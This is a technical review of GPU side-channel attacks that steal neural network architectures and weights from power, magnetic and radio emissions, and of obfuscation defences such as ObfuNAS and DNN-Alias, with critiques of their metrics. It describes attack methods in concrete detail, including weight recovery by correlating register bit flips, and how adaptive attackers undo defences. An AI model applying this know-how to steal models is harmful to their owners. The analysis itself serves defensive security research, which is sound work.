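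The noise in this test was fairly mild and didn't change the kernels' durations. A background load as strong as the network itself, like the one Maia and colleagues used, distorts the trace far more, so DeepSniffer's resistance to 30% noise is weak evidence about how well that defence works. Still, the result means an owner can't assume that a noisy trace hides the network's architecture.

Power masks on ordinary processors show why defences should be tested against attackers that are strong as well as adaptive. Pothukuchi and colleagues built Maya, a controller that makes a processor's power follow a moving target. *Defensive ML* (2023) tested this target against three types of classifier. It held against the two simpler ones but leaked information to a convolutional network, so a test with only the simpler two would have missed the leak.

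*NeuroUnlock* is probably not the strongest adaptive attack on obfuscation either. Its translator receives only the names and sizes of the layers, so it can't use other clues in the trace that might give away a fake layer, such as the low power draw one might expect from a convolution full of zeros. A single model trained to recover the original layers directly from disguised traces would keep that information. Until someone tries this, ReDLock's LER of about 0.6 is best read as an upper limit.

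### Is an LER near 1 safe?

Ahmadi and colleagues write that the LER should be "close to or higher than 1" for a defence to be safe. *DNN-Alias*, by largely the same group, repeats the rule, and its own defence had an LER close to 1 against *NeuroUnlock*. ReDLock does not meet this standard, even before translation.

Neither paper derives the threshold, but it makes some sense. An empty sequence has an LER of exactly 1, because every layer must be inserted to correct it, so an attack that scores 1 does no better by this measure than one that recovers nothing.

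LER counts the edits needed to recover the architecture but doesn't measure how hard they are to find. Suppose a defence adds a fake convolution after each layer of an eight-layer network. An attacker who reads all 16 layers perfectly still has eight to delete, so the LER is 8/8 = 1 and the network is safe by the rule. A blank page would get the same score, even though the 16-layer sequence contains the whole architecture. If the attacker notices that every second layer is fake, deleting those layers brings the LER to zero.

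The threshold is also easier for short networks to meet, because LER divides by the original network's length. Ten extra layers raise the LER to 0.91 for a network with 11 layers but to only 0.31 for one with 32. Li and colleagues noticed this in their own results, where the two VGG networks scored much higher than the deeper ResNets.

A high LER also does not mean that the attacker's copy will be bad. ReDLock had a higher LER than *NeurObfuscator*, but in *NeuroUnlock*'s training test, the surrogate built from ReDLock's disguise still learned, though more slowly, while the one built from *NeurObfuscator*'s disguise never learned anything.

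Zhou, Ren and Xu (2022), in *ObfuNAS*, give a more extreme example. They started with a network that classified 77.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and chose a disguise purely for how different it was from the original. A thief who recovered and trained the disguised network would get 93.02% accuracy. The original was a weak design, so a large change had a good chance of improving it, and few owners would bother to protect such a network. But a defence that only maximises LER cannot guard against this outcome, because LER does not measure accuracy.

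## Making layers look alike, or making the stolen design a poor one, 2022 to 2023

Zhou and colleagues built ObfuNAS to search for a disguised architecture that trains badly. An attacker can still recover that architecture, but even a perfect recovery gives them a poor copy of the original network. A year later, *DNN-Alias* tried instead to make all of a network's layers look alike in the trace.

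### A disguise that trains badly

ObfuNAS assumes an attacker who recovers the running network's architecture without error, including its connections and activation functions, and can train it as well as the owner could, on similar data. Only the weights stay secret. Under these assumptions, LER no longer matters, and the owner can predict the thief's result by training the disguised architecture from scratch and measuring its accuracy.

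The owner's model loses no accuracy because its trained weights include the zeros and ones that neutralise the fake parts. The thief starts from random weights, so the fake parts interfere with training.

Zhou and colleagues use seven changes. Three enlarge the network with wider layers, extra layers or bigger filters, much as *NeurObfuscator* does. Two replace an operation that has no weights with an equivalent convolution. For example, averaging a 3×3 patch is the same as applying a 3×3 filter in which every weight is 1/9, but a thief who copies the design has to train those weights. The last two add a connection between layers, either a plain shortcut or one with an operation on it, and the owner multiplies its output by zero.

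A fake shortcut can interfere with training even though it has no weights of its own. Suppose two layers process the same input $x$ and the network adds their results. With single numbers $w_1$ and $w_2$ in place of filters, the output is $y = w_1x + w_2x$. A shortcut from the first layer into the second turns this into

$$y = w_1x + w_2(w_1x + x), \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial w_1} = x(1 + w_2)$$

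The effect of adjusting $w_1$ used to depend only on the input. Now it also depends on $w_2$, and if $w_2$ is near −1, adjusting $w_1$ does almost nothing.

The search looks for the disguise $\pi$ with the largest error after training:

$$\pi^* = \underset{\pi \in \Omega}{\arg\max}\; \mathcal{L}(W_\pi; X_{\text{val}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{FLOPs}(\pi) < \tau$$

$\Omega$ is the set of disguises that the changes can produce, $W_\pi$ is the trained weights, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the error on the validation images $X_{\text{val}}$. FLOPs are the arithmetic operations in one run, and $\tau$ is the owner's limit on them. An evolutionary algorithm keeps the candidates with the lowest validation accuracy. The limit only rules out candidates that exceed it, so this search doesn't reward using all the operations allowed, whereas *NeurObfuscator*'s does.

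Training every candidate would take far too long, so Zhou and colleagues used public collections from research on automated architecture design. NAS-Bench-101 lists the measured accuracy of 423,000 architectures, NAS-Bench-301 includes a model that predicts accuracy for about $10^{18}$ more, and AlphaNet is a large trained network that contains many smaller ones. An owner whose network isn't in a collection like these would have to train candidates or build a predictor.

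### What the thief loses

Zhou and colleagues chose networks that were among the most accurate for the computation they need. These are the results on CIFAR-10 with no limit on extra computation:

| Original network | Its accuracy (%) | Copy of ObfuNAS disguise (%) | Extra FLOPs | Copy of *NeurObfuscator* disguise (%) | Extra FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-101, first | 84.61 | 82.65 | 0% | 87.11 | 437% |
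| NAS-Bench-101, second | 89.63 | 87.02 | 14% | 91.73 | 326% |
| NAS-Bench-101, third | 93.67 | 92.94 | 0% | 93.53 | 19% |
| NAS-Bench-301, first | 92.86 | 91.74 | 50% | 92.87 | 3% |
| NAS-Bench-301, second | 93.81 | 92.46 | 47% | 93.76 | 6% |
| NAS-Bench-301, third | 94.46 | 93.14 | 31% | 94.41 | 2% |
| NAS-Bench-301, fourth | 94.69 | 93.68 | 20% | 95.65 | 6% |

(The 95.65 is probably a misprint for 94.65. The paper gives that figure elsewhere for a disguise of the same network with the same FLOPs.)

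The thief's copy loses between 0.7 and 2.6 percentage points of accuracy. A fall from 93.81% to 92.46% means about 22% more mistakes. But on eight AlphaNet networks for ImageNet, where only the enlarging changes were available, the copies' accuracy changed by between −0.37 and +0.16 points, while the owner's computation rose by 12 to 39%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the disguise did so little partly because AlphaNet has skip connections, which make big networks easier to train.

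The comparison with *NeurObfuscator* is not very fair. The real tool works within a latency budget and would never choose a disguise with five times the computation. Zhou and colleagues also left out its changes to fusion and schedules, because ObfuNAS makes no changes at that level. A thief who copies the first disguise gains 2.5 points of accuracy but loses the computational efficiency that made the original worth stealing.

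Fake shortcuts worked best relative to the computation they added. For the first and third NAS-Bench-101 networks, the best disguise used only fake shortcuts. They do add a little work for the GPU, which has to read both inputs of the addition and write the result. This work barely changes the FLOP count, and the tests did not measure running time.

ObfuNAS also used no traces in its experiments, which is a bigger problem for a defence against emissions. A trace doesn't show how operations connect, so an attacker may not notice a fake shortcut and will then recover the original architecture. Adding a fake shortcut, ObfuNAS's lowest-overhead change, might therefore protect against the perfect attacker in the paper but not against a weaker one with a magnetic sensor.

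An adaptive attacker could also remove suspicious parts and retrain. The NAS-Bench-101 networks repeat one small cell with at most nine connections. If the owner added a single shortcut, the attacker could leave out each connection in turn, which would take at most nine training runs. The most accurate version would probably be the original.

### Making the layers alike

Attacks work because each type of layer leaves its own kind of record, and *DNN-Alias* tries to remove those differences. If every kernel left the same record, even an attacker who had trained on the defence couldn't label them. The method uses branching, deepening and skipping once more, and what is new is the goal of the search. For each quantity in the profiler's trace (computing cycles, memory reads and memory writes), it calculates the standard deviation across the network's $N$ kernels:

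$$\text{St.D} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

where $x_i$ is the value for kernel $i$ and $\bar{x}$ is the average. The lower the result, the more alike the kernels are. On ResNet-20, the standard deviation of the cycles fell from 80,321 to 54,448, or by 32%.

This has a real advantage over *NeurObfuscator*, whose search rewards errors by particular simulated attackers. *DNN-Alias* needs no attackers during the search, so it can't overfit to them. (The paper also calls the method independent of the hardware, but the search still runs and profiles every candidate on a GPU.)

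Standard deviation measures how much kernel durations vary, not whether an attacker can tell the kernels apart. For example, a network with two convolutions of 100 microseconds and two light operations of 10 has a standard deviation of about 52. Splitting each convolution in half gives four kernels of 50 microseconds and two of 10, which lowers the standard deviation to about 21. By this measure the network is much better protected, but an attacker can still tell the convolutions from the light operations by their duration.

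### A fitness formula that can ignore the layers

The stated goal of the search is sensible: minimise the sum of the standard deviations while keeping the running time $T$ within the budget, $T \leq (1+B)T^*$. Here $T^*$ is the original time and $B$ is the latency budget. But the fitness formula that the paper prints, where a lower score is better, is

$$\text{Fitness} = \sum_i \text{St.D}_i \cdot \left(\frac{T-(1+B)T^*}{T^*}\right)^2$$

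When the running time exactly meets the budget, the second factor is zero, so the whole score is zero however uneven the layers are. Suppose the original network takes 10 milliseconds and the budget is 20%, so the target is 12. A candidate with a total standard deviation of 80,000 that takes exactly 12 milliseconds gets a perfect score of 0. A candidate with a total of 20,000 that takes 11 milliseconds gets a worse score, 20,000 × 0.01 = 200, although it is faster and its layers are four times as even. As with *NeurObfuscator*'s score, going over the budget is penalized no more than staying under it by the same amount.

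Few candidates would hit the target exactly, and of two that miss it by the same amount, the one with more uniform layers still scores better. But the time factor can easily vary a hundredfold between candidates, while the standard deviation in the ResNet-20 example changed by a third. A search that actually used this formula would therefore mostly select networks whose slowdown is close to the target.

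The program may have used a better formula, since the pseudocode in the same paper multiplies the standard deviations by a "scaling" function that it doesn't define. The published formula also adds cycles to memory traffic without putting them on a common scale, so whichever has the largest numbers dominates. Discarding the candidates over budget and ranking the rest by their standard deviations, each divided by its value in the original network, would fix both problems.

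### How well it worked

The team disguised 700 random networks with a latency budget of 20% and ran an attack like DeepSniffer on them. The LER ranged from 0.3 to 3.5. *DNN-Alias* concludes that its method is about twice as resilient as *NeurObfuscator* and ReDLock, but it compares their average LERs, 0.62 and 0.73, with a "forecast" of 1.2 for its own method from a linear regression. The two averages nearly match the figures in *NeuroUnlock*, which came from 200 networks each, so they may not be from the same 700.

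The results on VGG-11, VGG-13, ResNet-20 and ResNet-32 are clearer:

| Comparison on the four standard networks | Average LER |
|---|---|
| Attack on the undisguised network | 0.05 |
| Attack on the network disguised by *DNN-Alias* | 1.8 |
| The same, after repair by *NeuroUnlock* | 0.9 |
| Attack on *NeurObfuscator*'s disguise, after repair by *NeuroUnlock* | 0.31 |
| True disguised architecture against the original | 0.1 |

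Tripling the latency budget from 20% to 60% raised the LER only from 1.7 to 1.96.

According to the last row of the table, the disguised networks actually differed from the originals by an average LER of only 0.1, or about two edits for a network with 20 layers. The paper offers this as evidence that small changes suffice. It also means that an attacker who read the disguised trace perfectly would score 0.1, so nearly all of the 1.8 comes from the predictors' errors. The predictors had been trained on 5,000 random networks, apparently without disguises. Retraining them on disguised networks won't help if balancing has made the layers indistinguishable, but it could undo most of the protection if the layers are only unfamiliar. The paper doesn't report that test.

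The defence was weakest against *NeuroUnlock*, which left an LER of 0.9 according to the results section and 1.1 according to the paper's summary. The paper's threshold for a safe defence is 1, which lies between the two figures. In a training test on VGG-11, the architecture that the attack recovered without *NeuroUnlock* never learned to classify CIFAR-10. The version that *NeuroUnlock* repaired learned about eight epochs (passes through the training pictures) later than the original and was 10% less accurate. That copy is worse than the one *NeuroUnlock* got from *NeurObfuscator*, but a thief might still find it useful.

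*DNN-Alias* increased memory-read time by 13% and memory-write time by 40% on average, while compute latency fell by 25%. This fall is odd because branching leaves the amount of arithmetic the same and the other two changes add to it. Perhaps the 25% is an average per kernel, which would fall when a big kernel is split into two small ones. A comparison table in the paper lists the total latency as about 1.4 times the original, halfway between the 20% and 60% budgets.

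### Transfer attacks work without the architecture

The team also tested whether *DNN-Alias* stops transfer attacks on VGG-11:

| Surrogate | Inputs that fooled VGG-11 |
|---|---|
| Architecture recovered without a defence | 98% |
| Architecture misread from *DNN-Alias*'s disguise | 0.2% |
| The same, after repair by *NeuroUnlock* | 51% |
| Public GoogLeNet | 14% |
| Public Inception-V3 | 48% |
| Public ResNet-34 | 88% |

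The fall from 98% to 0.2% may overstate the defence's success, because the surrogate behind the 0.2% is presumably the one that never learned to classify pictures. Pictures that fool such a network are unlikely to fool any other. An attacker would notice during training that the copy was useless and could use the public ResNet-34 instead.

*DNN-Alias* counters that an attacker who doesn't know the architecture can't tell which public network to choose. This argument is weak, because in the paper's scenario the attacker can see the target network's answers. Twenty trial pictures from each of the three public surrogates would fool VGG-11 about 3, 10 and 18 times, so the attacker could easily identify the best one. The attacker may not have to choose at all, since the paper also describes altering pictures to fool several surrogates at once.

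Obfuscation leaves the network's answers the same for every input, including its wrong answers to altered pictures, so the ResNet-34 surrogate works exactly as well as before. Obfuscation can remove only the advantage of knowing the true architecture over guessing it, which for VGG-11 was the difference between 98% and 88%. The 2021 tests by Maia and colleagues mostly found a similarly small advantage, or none.

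An owner who fears transfer attacks would probably do better to change how the network responds to altered inputs. *Evolving Architectures with Gradient Misalignment toward Low Adversarial Transferability* (2021) evolved unconventional architectures and trained them to have gradients (which show how small changes to a picture affect the output) that point in different directions from those of a reference network, a ResNet-34. The evolved networks resisted altered pictures made with ResNet-18, VGG, DenseNet and SqueezeNet, which fooled the ResNet-34 even when it had the same training.

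Those surrogates all had public architectures. A surrogate with the evolved network's own architecture might do much better. If so, the owner of an unusual network would have good reason to hide its architecture, especially if no public network is a close substitute.

### Later work, 2024 to 2026

*AdvProtego* (2026), by Yan, Chang and colleagues, pursued both aims without changing the network. The researchers train their own version of the attack and calculate what extra memory traffic would make it fail, using the same methods that attackers use to alter pictures. Small dummy kernels then read and write that much memory at planned moments during inference. These kernels can add traffic but can't remove it or control how long the network's own kernels take, so the calculation allows only changes they can make.

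For the first aim, the dummy kernels make the recovered architecture as different from the true one as possible. On an RTX 4080 with random ImageNet networks, this gave an LER of 1.57, compared with 0.56 and 0.58 for two older kinds of noise. For the second aim, Yan and colleagues run an architecture search in reverse to find a very bad network, then lead the attacker towards it. The bad network was 13.6 percentage points less accurate than the original, and the architectures the attack recovered were 10.3 points less accurate.

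That is several times what ObfuNAS achieved, because a disguise in ObfuNAS has to be able to compute everything the original can, which limits how bad it can be. A false trace has no such restriction. But a loss of 10 points might warn the thief that something is wrong, while a loss of one or two could pass for bad luck in training.

Yan and colleagues report only 0.09% more latency. (They also list a 1% loss of accuracy for owners who use ObfuNAS, but in ObfuNAS's own results that loss falls on the thief's copy.)

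In this form, *AdvProtego* is unlikely to work against a sensor. Its GPU traces came from profiling tools, and its dummy kernels read or wrote at most one kilobyte. A single convolution from 64 to 128 channels on an image 112 pixels wide reads about 3.5 megabytes, 3,500 times as much. A profiler can register the extra kilobyte, but a magnetic sensor or a radio receiver almost certainly can't. Larger dummy kernels might show up in an emission, but they would add more overhead.

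The tests against adaptive attackers are also incomplete. Filtering the GPU traces reduced the LER from 1.57 to between 0.89 and 1.23. Yan and colleagues call this a marginal improvement for the attacker, but the best filter cut the LER by 43%. They don't report results for an attacker who trains on protected traces, the method *NeuroUnlock* used to beat *NeurObfuscator*.

Other recent work addresses theft by other means. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (2026) compared several obfuscation methods for models run on users' own devices. Splitting layers changed the network's structure the most, and inserting layers changed it the least. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that branching raised the LER more than deepening or skipping did. *Phantom*, by Bai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, adds obfuscation layers that make a stolen model perform badly while authorised users get normal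 results. The defence needs a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor, so software alone can't provide it.

Zhou, Ren and Xu (2024), in *ArchLock*, gave up on disguises. They search for an architecture that is good at the owner's task and bad at others, and the owner runs that architecture openly. Since nobody knows what a thief will want to do, the search invents tasks at a chosen degree of similarity to the owner's. It then ranks the candidates on each task, with 1 as the best rank, and picks the one with the highest value of

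$$f = T_{\text{rank}} - 2\,S_{\text{rank}}$$

where $S_{\text{rank}}$ is the rank on the owner's task and $T_{\text{rank}}$ the combined rank on the invented ones. An architecture that comes 5th on the owner's task and 40th on the others scores 30, while one that comes first on both scores −1. In tests on two public collections, this reduced performance on other tasks by up to 30% and 50%, and the owner lost less than 2%. An adaptive attacker has no disguise to undo here, but a thief who wants to compete with the owner on the same task gets a good design.

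## Capture from metres away and the recovery of weights, 2022 to 2026

ArchLock does not hide the architecture, but most owners still want to hide it. This became harder after 2021, when researchers learned to read a GPU's radio signal from the next room. On small boards, they also began to recover the weights. Some defences that looked adequate against a sensor on the power cable are much less effective against these attacks.

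### Reading layers by eye, through a wall

In *CLAIRVOYANCE* (2022), Liang, Zhan and colleagues recorded the radio waves of an RTX 2080 from 2 metres away, first in the open and then through a 16-centimetre drywall partition. They could pick out the main layers of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 in the traces by eye, because a convolution began with a burst of memory traffic and ended with a gap. Short operations such as ReLU and pooling were hard to see. The team inferred pooling when a convolution took about half as long as the one before it, since something had probably shrunk the image in between.

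A convolution's duration also revealed its settings. For one input size, a 3×3 convolution lasted about 14,200 samples with 32 filters, about 27,500 with 64 and about 52,800 with 128. Some settings had overlapping durations, and the team expected to need several recordings to tell them apart.

Liang and colleagues suggested three defences. They had some evidence for the first, which was to shrink the inputs. A single picture 96 pixels wide gave a usable trace, but the layers disappeared from the trace with batches of three pictures 28 pixels wide. They did not test the other two, which were to run a small network alongside the real one and to insert many short layers, such as ten ReLUs between two convolutions. Repeating a ReLU does not change the output. The extra layers might confuse a person counting steps, but the 2021 attack by Maia and colleagues merged neighbouring operations of the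 same type, so it would have turned ten ReLUs into one.

### ModelSpy

Four years later, Xiao and colleagues automated the reading of traces with ModelSpy. They tested it on five consumer cards (the RTX 3060, 3060 Ti, 3070, 4060 and 4060 Ti) with 260 networks that were not in its training data. These included transformers, the design behind language models, as well as convolutional and recurrent networks. On average, ModelSpy identified the correct layer type for 97.6% of the moments in a trace and got 94.0% of the hyperparameters right.

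ModelSpy uses the whole recording to interpret each moment, whereas the 2021 attack used 128 readings at a time. The wider context makes up for much of the noise. ModelSpy also estimates each layer's settings separately, without a solver that forces all the layers into one chain, so an unused branch would probably no longer corrupt the recovered sizes of the real layers around it, as it could in 2021. The branch's extra operations would still appear in the recovered sequence.

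The 97.6% slightly overstates how well ModelSpy recovers the layers, because long layers fill most of a trace. Suppose a convolution lasts 9.7 milliseconds and the ReLU after it lasts 0.3. An attack that labels all 10 milliseconds a convolution gets 97% of the moments right but misses one of the two layers, for an LER of 0.5. ModelSpy's LER averaged 0.14, ranging from about 0.05 on variants of AlexNet to 0.20 on ResNet-101, which has many more layers and connections that skip over some of them.

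Errors of that size hardly reduce the accuracy of a copied network. Xiao and colleagues trained surrogates of four networks on CIFAR-10 from the recovered architectures, and all came within one percentage point of the originals' accuracy. One of the four was ResNet-101, so an LER of around 0.2 may offer no protection against copying.

They also tried transfer attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers:

| Original network | Success with recovered architecture (%) | With true architecture (%) | With best alternative (%) |
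|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 44 | 47 | 17 (VGG) |
| VGG | 49 | 49 | 40 (ResNet-101) |
| ResNet-34 | 64 | 68 | 60 (ResNet-101) |
| ResNet-101 | 56 | 58 | 56 (ResNet-34) |
| Vision transformer | 59 | 59 | 24 (several surrogates combined) |

The side channel again helped the attacker very little with the ResNets. It helped much more with the vision transformer, because none of the alternatives was a transformer. An attacker who knew only that the target was some kind of vision transformer might have done nearly as well, but the experiment didn't include a second vision transformer to test this.

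Unlike the 2021 attacker, ModelSpy's attacker submits no queries and doesn't need to know the batch size or the input size. Limiting what a suspicious user may send is therefore no defence, because the attacker can wait for other customers' queries. Limits that apply to everyone might still help, though ModelSpy's tests included no small batches.

At 5 metres from an RTX 3060 Ti, ModelSpy labelled 86.7% of moments correctly and got 81.7% of hyperparameters right. At 7 metres, it labelled only 42.3% of moments correctly. Xiao and colleagues put the working range at 6 metres, but a preliminary test with a bigger antenna succeeded from more than 10 metres, so an owner can't treat 6 metres as a safe distance.

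Walls reduced accuracy only slightly. For layers, it fell from 97.1% in the open to about 96% behind wood, concrete or glass. For hyperparameters, it fell from 88.4% to 85.7% behind concrete, the worst case.

### Where ModelSpy does badly

One untested defence is to give a network even-width filters, an unfamiliar design that ModelSpy recovers poorly. The owner could do this without retraining by adding one row and one column of zeros to each 3×3 filter to make it 4×4, much like *NeurObfuscator*'s filter widening. This would raise the number of multiplications from 9 to 16, or by 78%.

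At 10,000 readings a second, an attacker may miss a kernel that lasts less than a tenth of a millisecond. ModelSpy got only 78.3% of hyperparameters right for LSTMs, recurrent layers that run as many small kernels. Splitting a big convolution into small kernels probably wouldn't hide it, because the pieces would run one after another and still add up to one long plateau in the signal. The owner would have to mix pieces of different layers. Merging a whole network into one kernel, as some engineers do for speed, may come closer to that, since one layer can start before the previous one has finished.

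Xiao and colleagues also trained the attack on one GPU and tested it on another. Average layer accuracy was 91.6% within the 30 series, 85.5% within the 40 series and 70.5% between generations. (Their text swaps the first two figures.) Keeping the GPU model secret may therefore help, but only until the attacker finds out the model or trains on several. All five cards were consumer models. Data-centre GPUs mostly use a different kind of memory and might radiate quite differently.

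Large language models often run on several GPUs, each handling some of the layers, so a receiver picks up a mixture of signals from different parts of the network. Xiao and colleagues suggest separating the signals with several antennas but leave this to future work. They show recordings labelled ChatGPT and Llama in which the steps are visible, but they don't try to recover either architecture.

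This last weakness might be the most useful one for an owner. If two GPUs split a neural network between them, the second can finish one batch while the first starts the next. Each GPU's signals then mask the other's, and both GPUs do useful work, whereas a background load wastes computing. The owner would need a second GPU and would have to move data between the two, but would also get more answers per second. The owner would still need to measure how well the signals mask each other.

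### Jamming and dummy inferences

Xiao and colleagues propose two countermeasures. The first is to jam the signal with other radio waves. Their evidence comes from a Wi-Fi access point that was passing data to a nearby device. When the access point was 1 metre from the computer, ModelSpy's accuracy fell from 97.1% to 88.4% on layers and from 88.4% to 80.7% on hyperparameters. At 2 metres, its accuracy on layers was 96.6%, almost the same as without the access point.

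An accuracy loss of about eight points may do more damage than it seems. At about the same accuracy, the 2021 method had an LER of 0.49 on radio signals. ModelSpy's LER under interference might also have been high, but the paper doesn't report it. The access point's channel was only close to the receiver's, so it was not a proper jammer. A real jammer would have to cover the whole band from 5 to 6 GHz, because the GPU's signal spreads across it. Xiao and colleagues object that this would disrupt Wi-Fi. A jammer is also extra hardware, and deliberate jamming is illegal in many countries.

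Their second proposal is a form of background load, in which the GPU runs dummy inferences at the same time as the real one. They warn that this can slow the real inference considerably and cost an AI company money. If a service's GPUs are already fully busy, running one dummy of the same size for every real inference would roughly double the number of GPUs the service needs.

Xiao and colleagues didn't test this defence. They write that earlier work had shown it to be effective and cite *MagTracer* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023), which has the same first author but a different subject. *MagTracer* detects malware that secretly mines cryptocurrency on someone's GPU. Mining repeats the same calculation, which makes the magnetic field pulse about 1,500 times a second on a GTX 1080 Ti. A sensor outside the computer's case can detect these pulses from more than 20 centimetres away.

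Other programs on the GPU disturbed this signal. In one short recording, a graphics program made the pulse disappear completely, but the detector recovered it by combining 75 short recordings, about a second's worth. The team ran the miner alongside 16 other programs, including games, image processing and neural network training. The detector still caught more than 96.5% of the mining as long as the other program slowed the miner by less than 79%.

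*MagTracer* gives little support for dummy inferences as a defence. It tested only whether a detector could tell if a GPU was mining, and a background load interfered much with detection only when it took most of the GPU from the miner. Recovering an architecture requires far more detail, so a lighter load might be enough to prevent it, as the 2021 test by Maia and colleagues suggests. But no one has measured how many dummy inferences an owner would need against an adaptive attacker who uses radio signals.

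### Why the architecture comes before the weights

A thief who has only a network's architecture still has to train the network. Horvath and colleagues showed with BarraCUDA that a probe close to a GPU can recover at least some of the weights. Their attack assumes that the thief already knows the architecture.

The reason lies in how a GPU computes a convolution. It can't add up all the products of inputs and weights at once, so it keeps a running total:

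$$s_j = s_{j-1} + w_j x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is an input, $w_j$ the weight that multiplies it and $s_j$ the total so far. Each new total overwrites the old one in the chip's registers, and the emission depends slightly on how many bits change. An attacker who knows the inputs and the previous total can try every plausible value of $w_j$, predict how many bits each would change over many runs, and keep the value whose predictions best match the recordings. A 16-bit weight between −5 and 5 has about 35,000 possible values.

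Recovering weights this way only works if the attacker knows which inputs meet which weights, and in what order. For example, if the inputs are 4, 5 and 6 and the weights are 2, −1 and 3, adding the products from left to right gives running totals of 8, 3 and 21. Adding them from right to left gives 18, 13 and 21. The final total is the same, but predictions based on the wrong order won't match the signal. The size and type of the layer help determine the order. For deeper layers, the attacker also has to calculate the earlier layers' outputs.

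The attacker also needs the architecture to prepare the attack. Horvath and colleagues first ran networks with the target's architecture on their own board of the same model, changing one weight at a time to find when it affects the signal.

Hiding the architecture should therefore slow down the theft of weights, but only if the disguise makes the attacker misread the network that is actually running. ObfuNAS assumes that the thief will read the disguised network perfectly and then get a poor model from training it. A thief who steals the weights doesn't have to train anything. The stolen weights would include the zeros that switch off the fake parts, so the copy would work, and the zeros would show which parts to delete. The same applies to NeurObfuscator's fake layers.

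So far, researchers have recovered only small parts of networks:

| Attack | GPU | Recovered | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Nano | 9,564 parameters from the first two convolutions | up to 20 million |
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Orin Nano | 316 parameters from the first convolution | up to 3 million |
| *Kraken*, close to the chip | Jetson Orin Nano | all 288 weights of the first layer | about 100,000 on average |
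| *Kraken*, from 1 metre | RTX 4090 | the best guess was right for one of three weights | 2 million |

BarraCUDA targeted EfficientNet, a real image classifier with millions of weights. At six minutes of computing per 16-bit weight, recovering a million weights would take one GPU about 11 years. The work is easy to split among many GPUs, and Horvath and colleagues think a well-funded company or state could manage it. With 8-bit weights, deeper layers are harder to attack because each total on the Orin Nano combines four unknown weights, which gives about 4.3 billion combinations to try.

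The newer attack, *Kraken*, needed fewer recordings, partly because it extracted more information from each one. A filter slides across the picture, so the same weight affects the signal at many moments. In one case, combining the signal from three of those moments cut the number of recordings needed to about 10,000. However, the attacker had to choose the inputs and set most of them to zero so that only one unknown weight had an effect at a time.

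The same team attacked Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, on an RTX 4090 from a metre away and through glass. They assumed that the attacker already knew seven weights and wanted the eighth. In three such tests, the true value ranked first, fifth and twelfth among 5,106 candidates. They describe the practical use as limited. The attack would matter sooner to an owner who has adapted a public model with LoRA, a common method that changes only a small share of the weights, because a thief would need to recover only those.

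### Irregular timing delays the attack

GPUs already have some accidental protection against weight recovery. The time at which a GPU processes a particular weight varies slightly between runs, because the scheduler doesn't start threads (the small parallel pieces of a kernel) at fixed times and the clock isn't perfectly steady. An attacker who measures at the same point in every run will often capture a different calculation.

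This raises the number of recordings without removing the signal. In side-channel analysis, the number needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the correlation between prediction and measurement. If a weight turns up at the expected moment in a fraction $p$ of runs, the correlation falls to about $p$ times its former value, and the number of recordings rises from $N$ to

$$N' \approx \frac{N}{p^2}$$

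With $p = 1/4$, the attacker needs 16 times as many recordings. An owner can't rely on this protection for long, because the attacker can also shift the recordings until they line up, as Horvath and colleagues did for BarraCUDA. In *Kraken* they averaged over a few neighbouring clock cycles, which captures a weight that arrives slightly early or late.

More threads didn't help much either. On the Orin Nano, raising the batch size from 1 to 16 increased the threads in the first layer from 512 to 7,232. The number of recordings sufficient for the attack rose only from about 300,000 to 500,000, because the chip can run only some of those threads at once. Horvath and colleagues expect background load on a small GPU to add little protection for a similar reason. A big layer takes up most of the chip, so another program's kernel often has to wait until that layer has finished and adds no noise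 while the layer is running.

A defender could deliberately randomise the order of the multiplications within a layer, as *BarraCUDA* proposes, though nobody has tested this on a GPU. In a 3×3 filter with one input channel, each of the nine products would come first in one run out of nine. An attacker who watched only the first product would need about 81 times as many recordings, or 24 million instead of 300,000. That is a real obstacle, but some weights on the Jetson Nano already took 20 million recordings, and collecting recordings there took ten days.

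Masking, another of the proposals, combines the data with random numbers so that the attacker can't predict the totals. For a simple multiplication, the GPU could pick a new random number $r$ in every run and calculate

$$w(x-r) + wr = wx$$

The result is the same, but the attacker knows neither $x-r$ nor $r$. This takes two multiplications instead of one. Operations such as ReLU are harder to mask because they can't be split into a sum in this way. Cryptographers also know of attacks on masking that combine several moments of a recording, so masking would make an attack even harder but not impossible.

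The proposal that adds the least computation is to start each total with the filter's bias, a constant that the layer normally adds at the end. The attacker then has to guess the bias and the first weight together. With 16 bits each, there are 65,536 times as many combinations to try, which lengthens the search on one GPU from six minutes to about 273 days. The defence adds almost no computation because the layer has to add the bias anyway. But it protects only the start of each filter, and it doesn't work for the 8-bit version, where the bias has a different number format, or for EfficientNet, whose convolutions have no biases.

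None of these three changes would hide the architecture. Shuffling or masking the arithmetic inside a layer still leaves the layer's plateau in the trace, so an owner who wants to protect both the architecture and the weights would need separate defences. Against a distant receiver, *Kraken* recommends metal shielding, which would make masking and shuffling unnecessary in that case.

### The GPU's own sensors

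All these attackers need to be near the machine. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the GPU's built-in sensors. NVIDIA's tools show a card's power draw and temperature to ordinary users. The readings cover the whole card even when a cloud provider has divided it among several customers, so one customer can see the effects of another's work.

The team took about seven readings a second for two minutes while a transformer ran repeatedly on an A40, a data-centre GPU. That is far too slow to distinguish single layers, but the readings reflect the network's overall size, because a bigger transformer draws more power and warms the card faster. A classifier named the right family for published language models 89% of the time on average, and for published vision models 85%. Within the families they tested, it got the number of layers or attention heads right every time,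 but it was choosing among a few known models. In one of those tests there were only two, so guessing would have been right half the time.

Background load did little to stop this attack. With matrix multiplications running on the same card, the classifier still identified 89% of the families on average, and it did only slightly worse with up to four programs running at once. Arefin and Serwadda had more success with matrix multiplications, probably because they kept raising the load until the attack failed, whereas Chaudhuri and colleagues ran ordinary workloads. An owner can't assume that other users' programs on a shared GPU will provide enough noise.

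Chaudhuri and colleagues propose a software defence that they did not test. The owner would make several versions of a transformer by pruning it (removing its less useful parts) and by training smaller networks to imitate it, then pick a version at random for each inference. This would hide the original, but every version has to be good enough to serve customers, so a thief who recovers one still gets a decent design, which may also need less computing power. Over two minutes, the random choices would also average out to a fairly steady pattern, which an adaptive attacker could learn.

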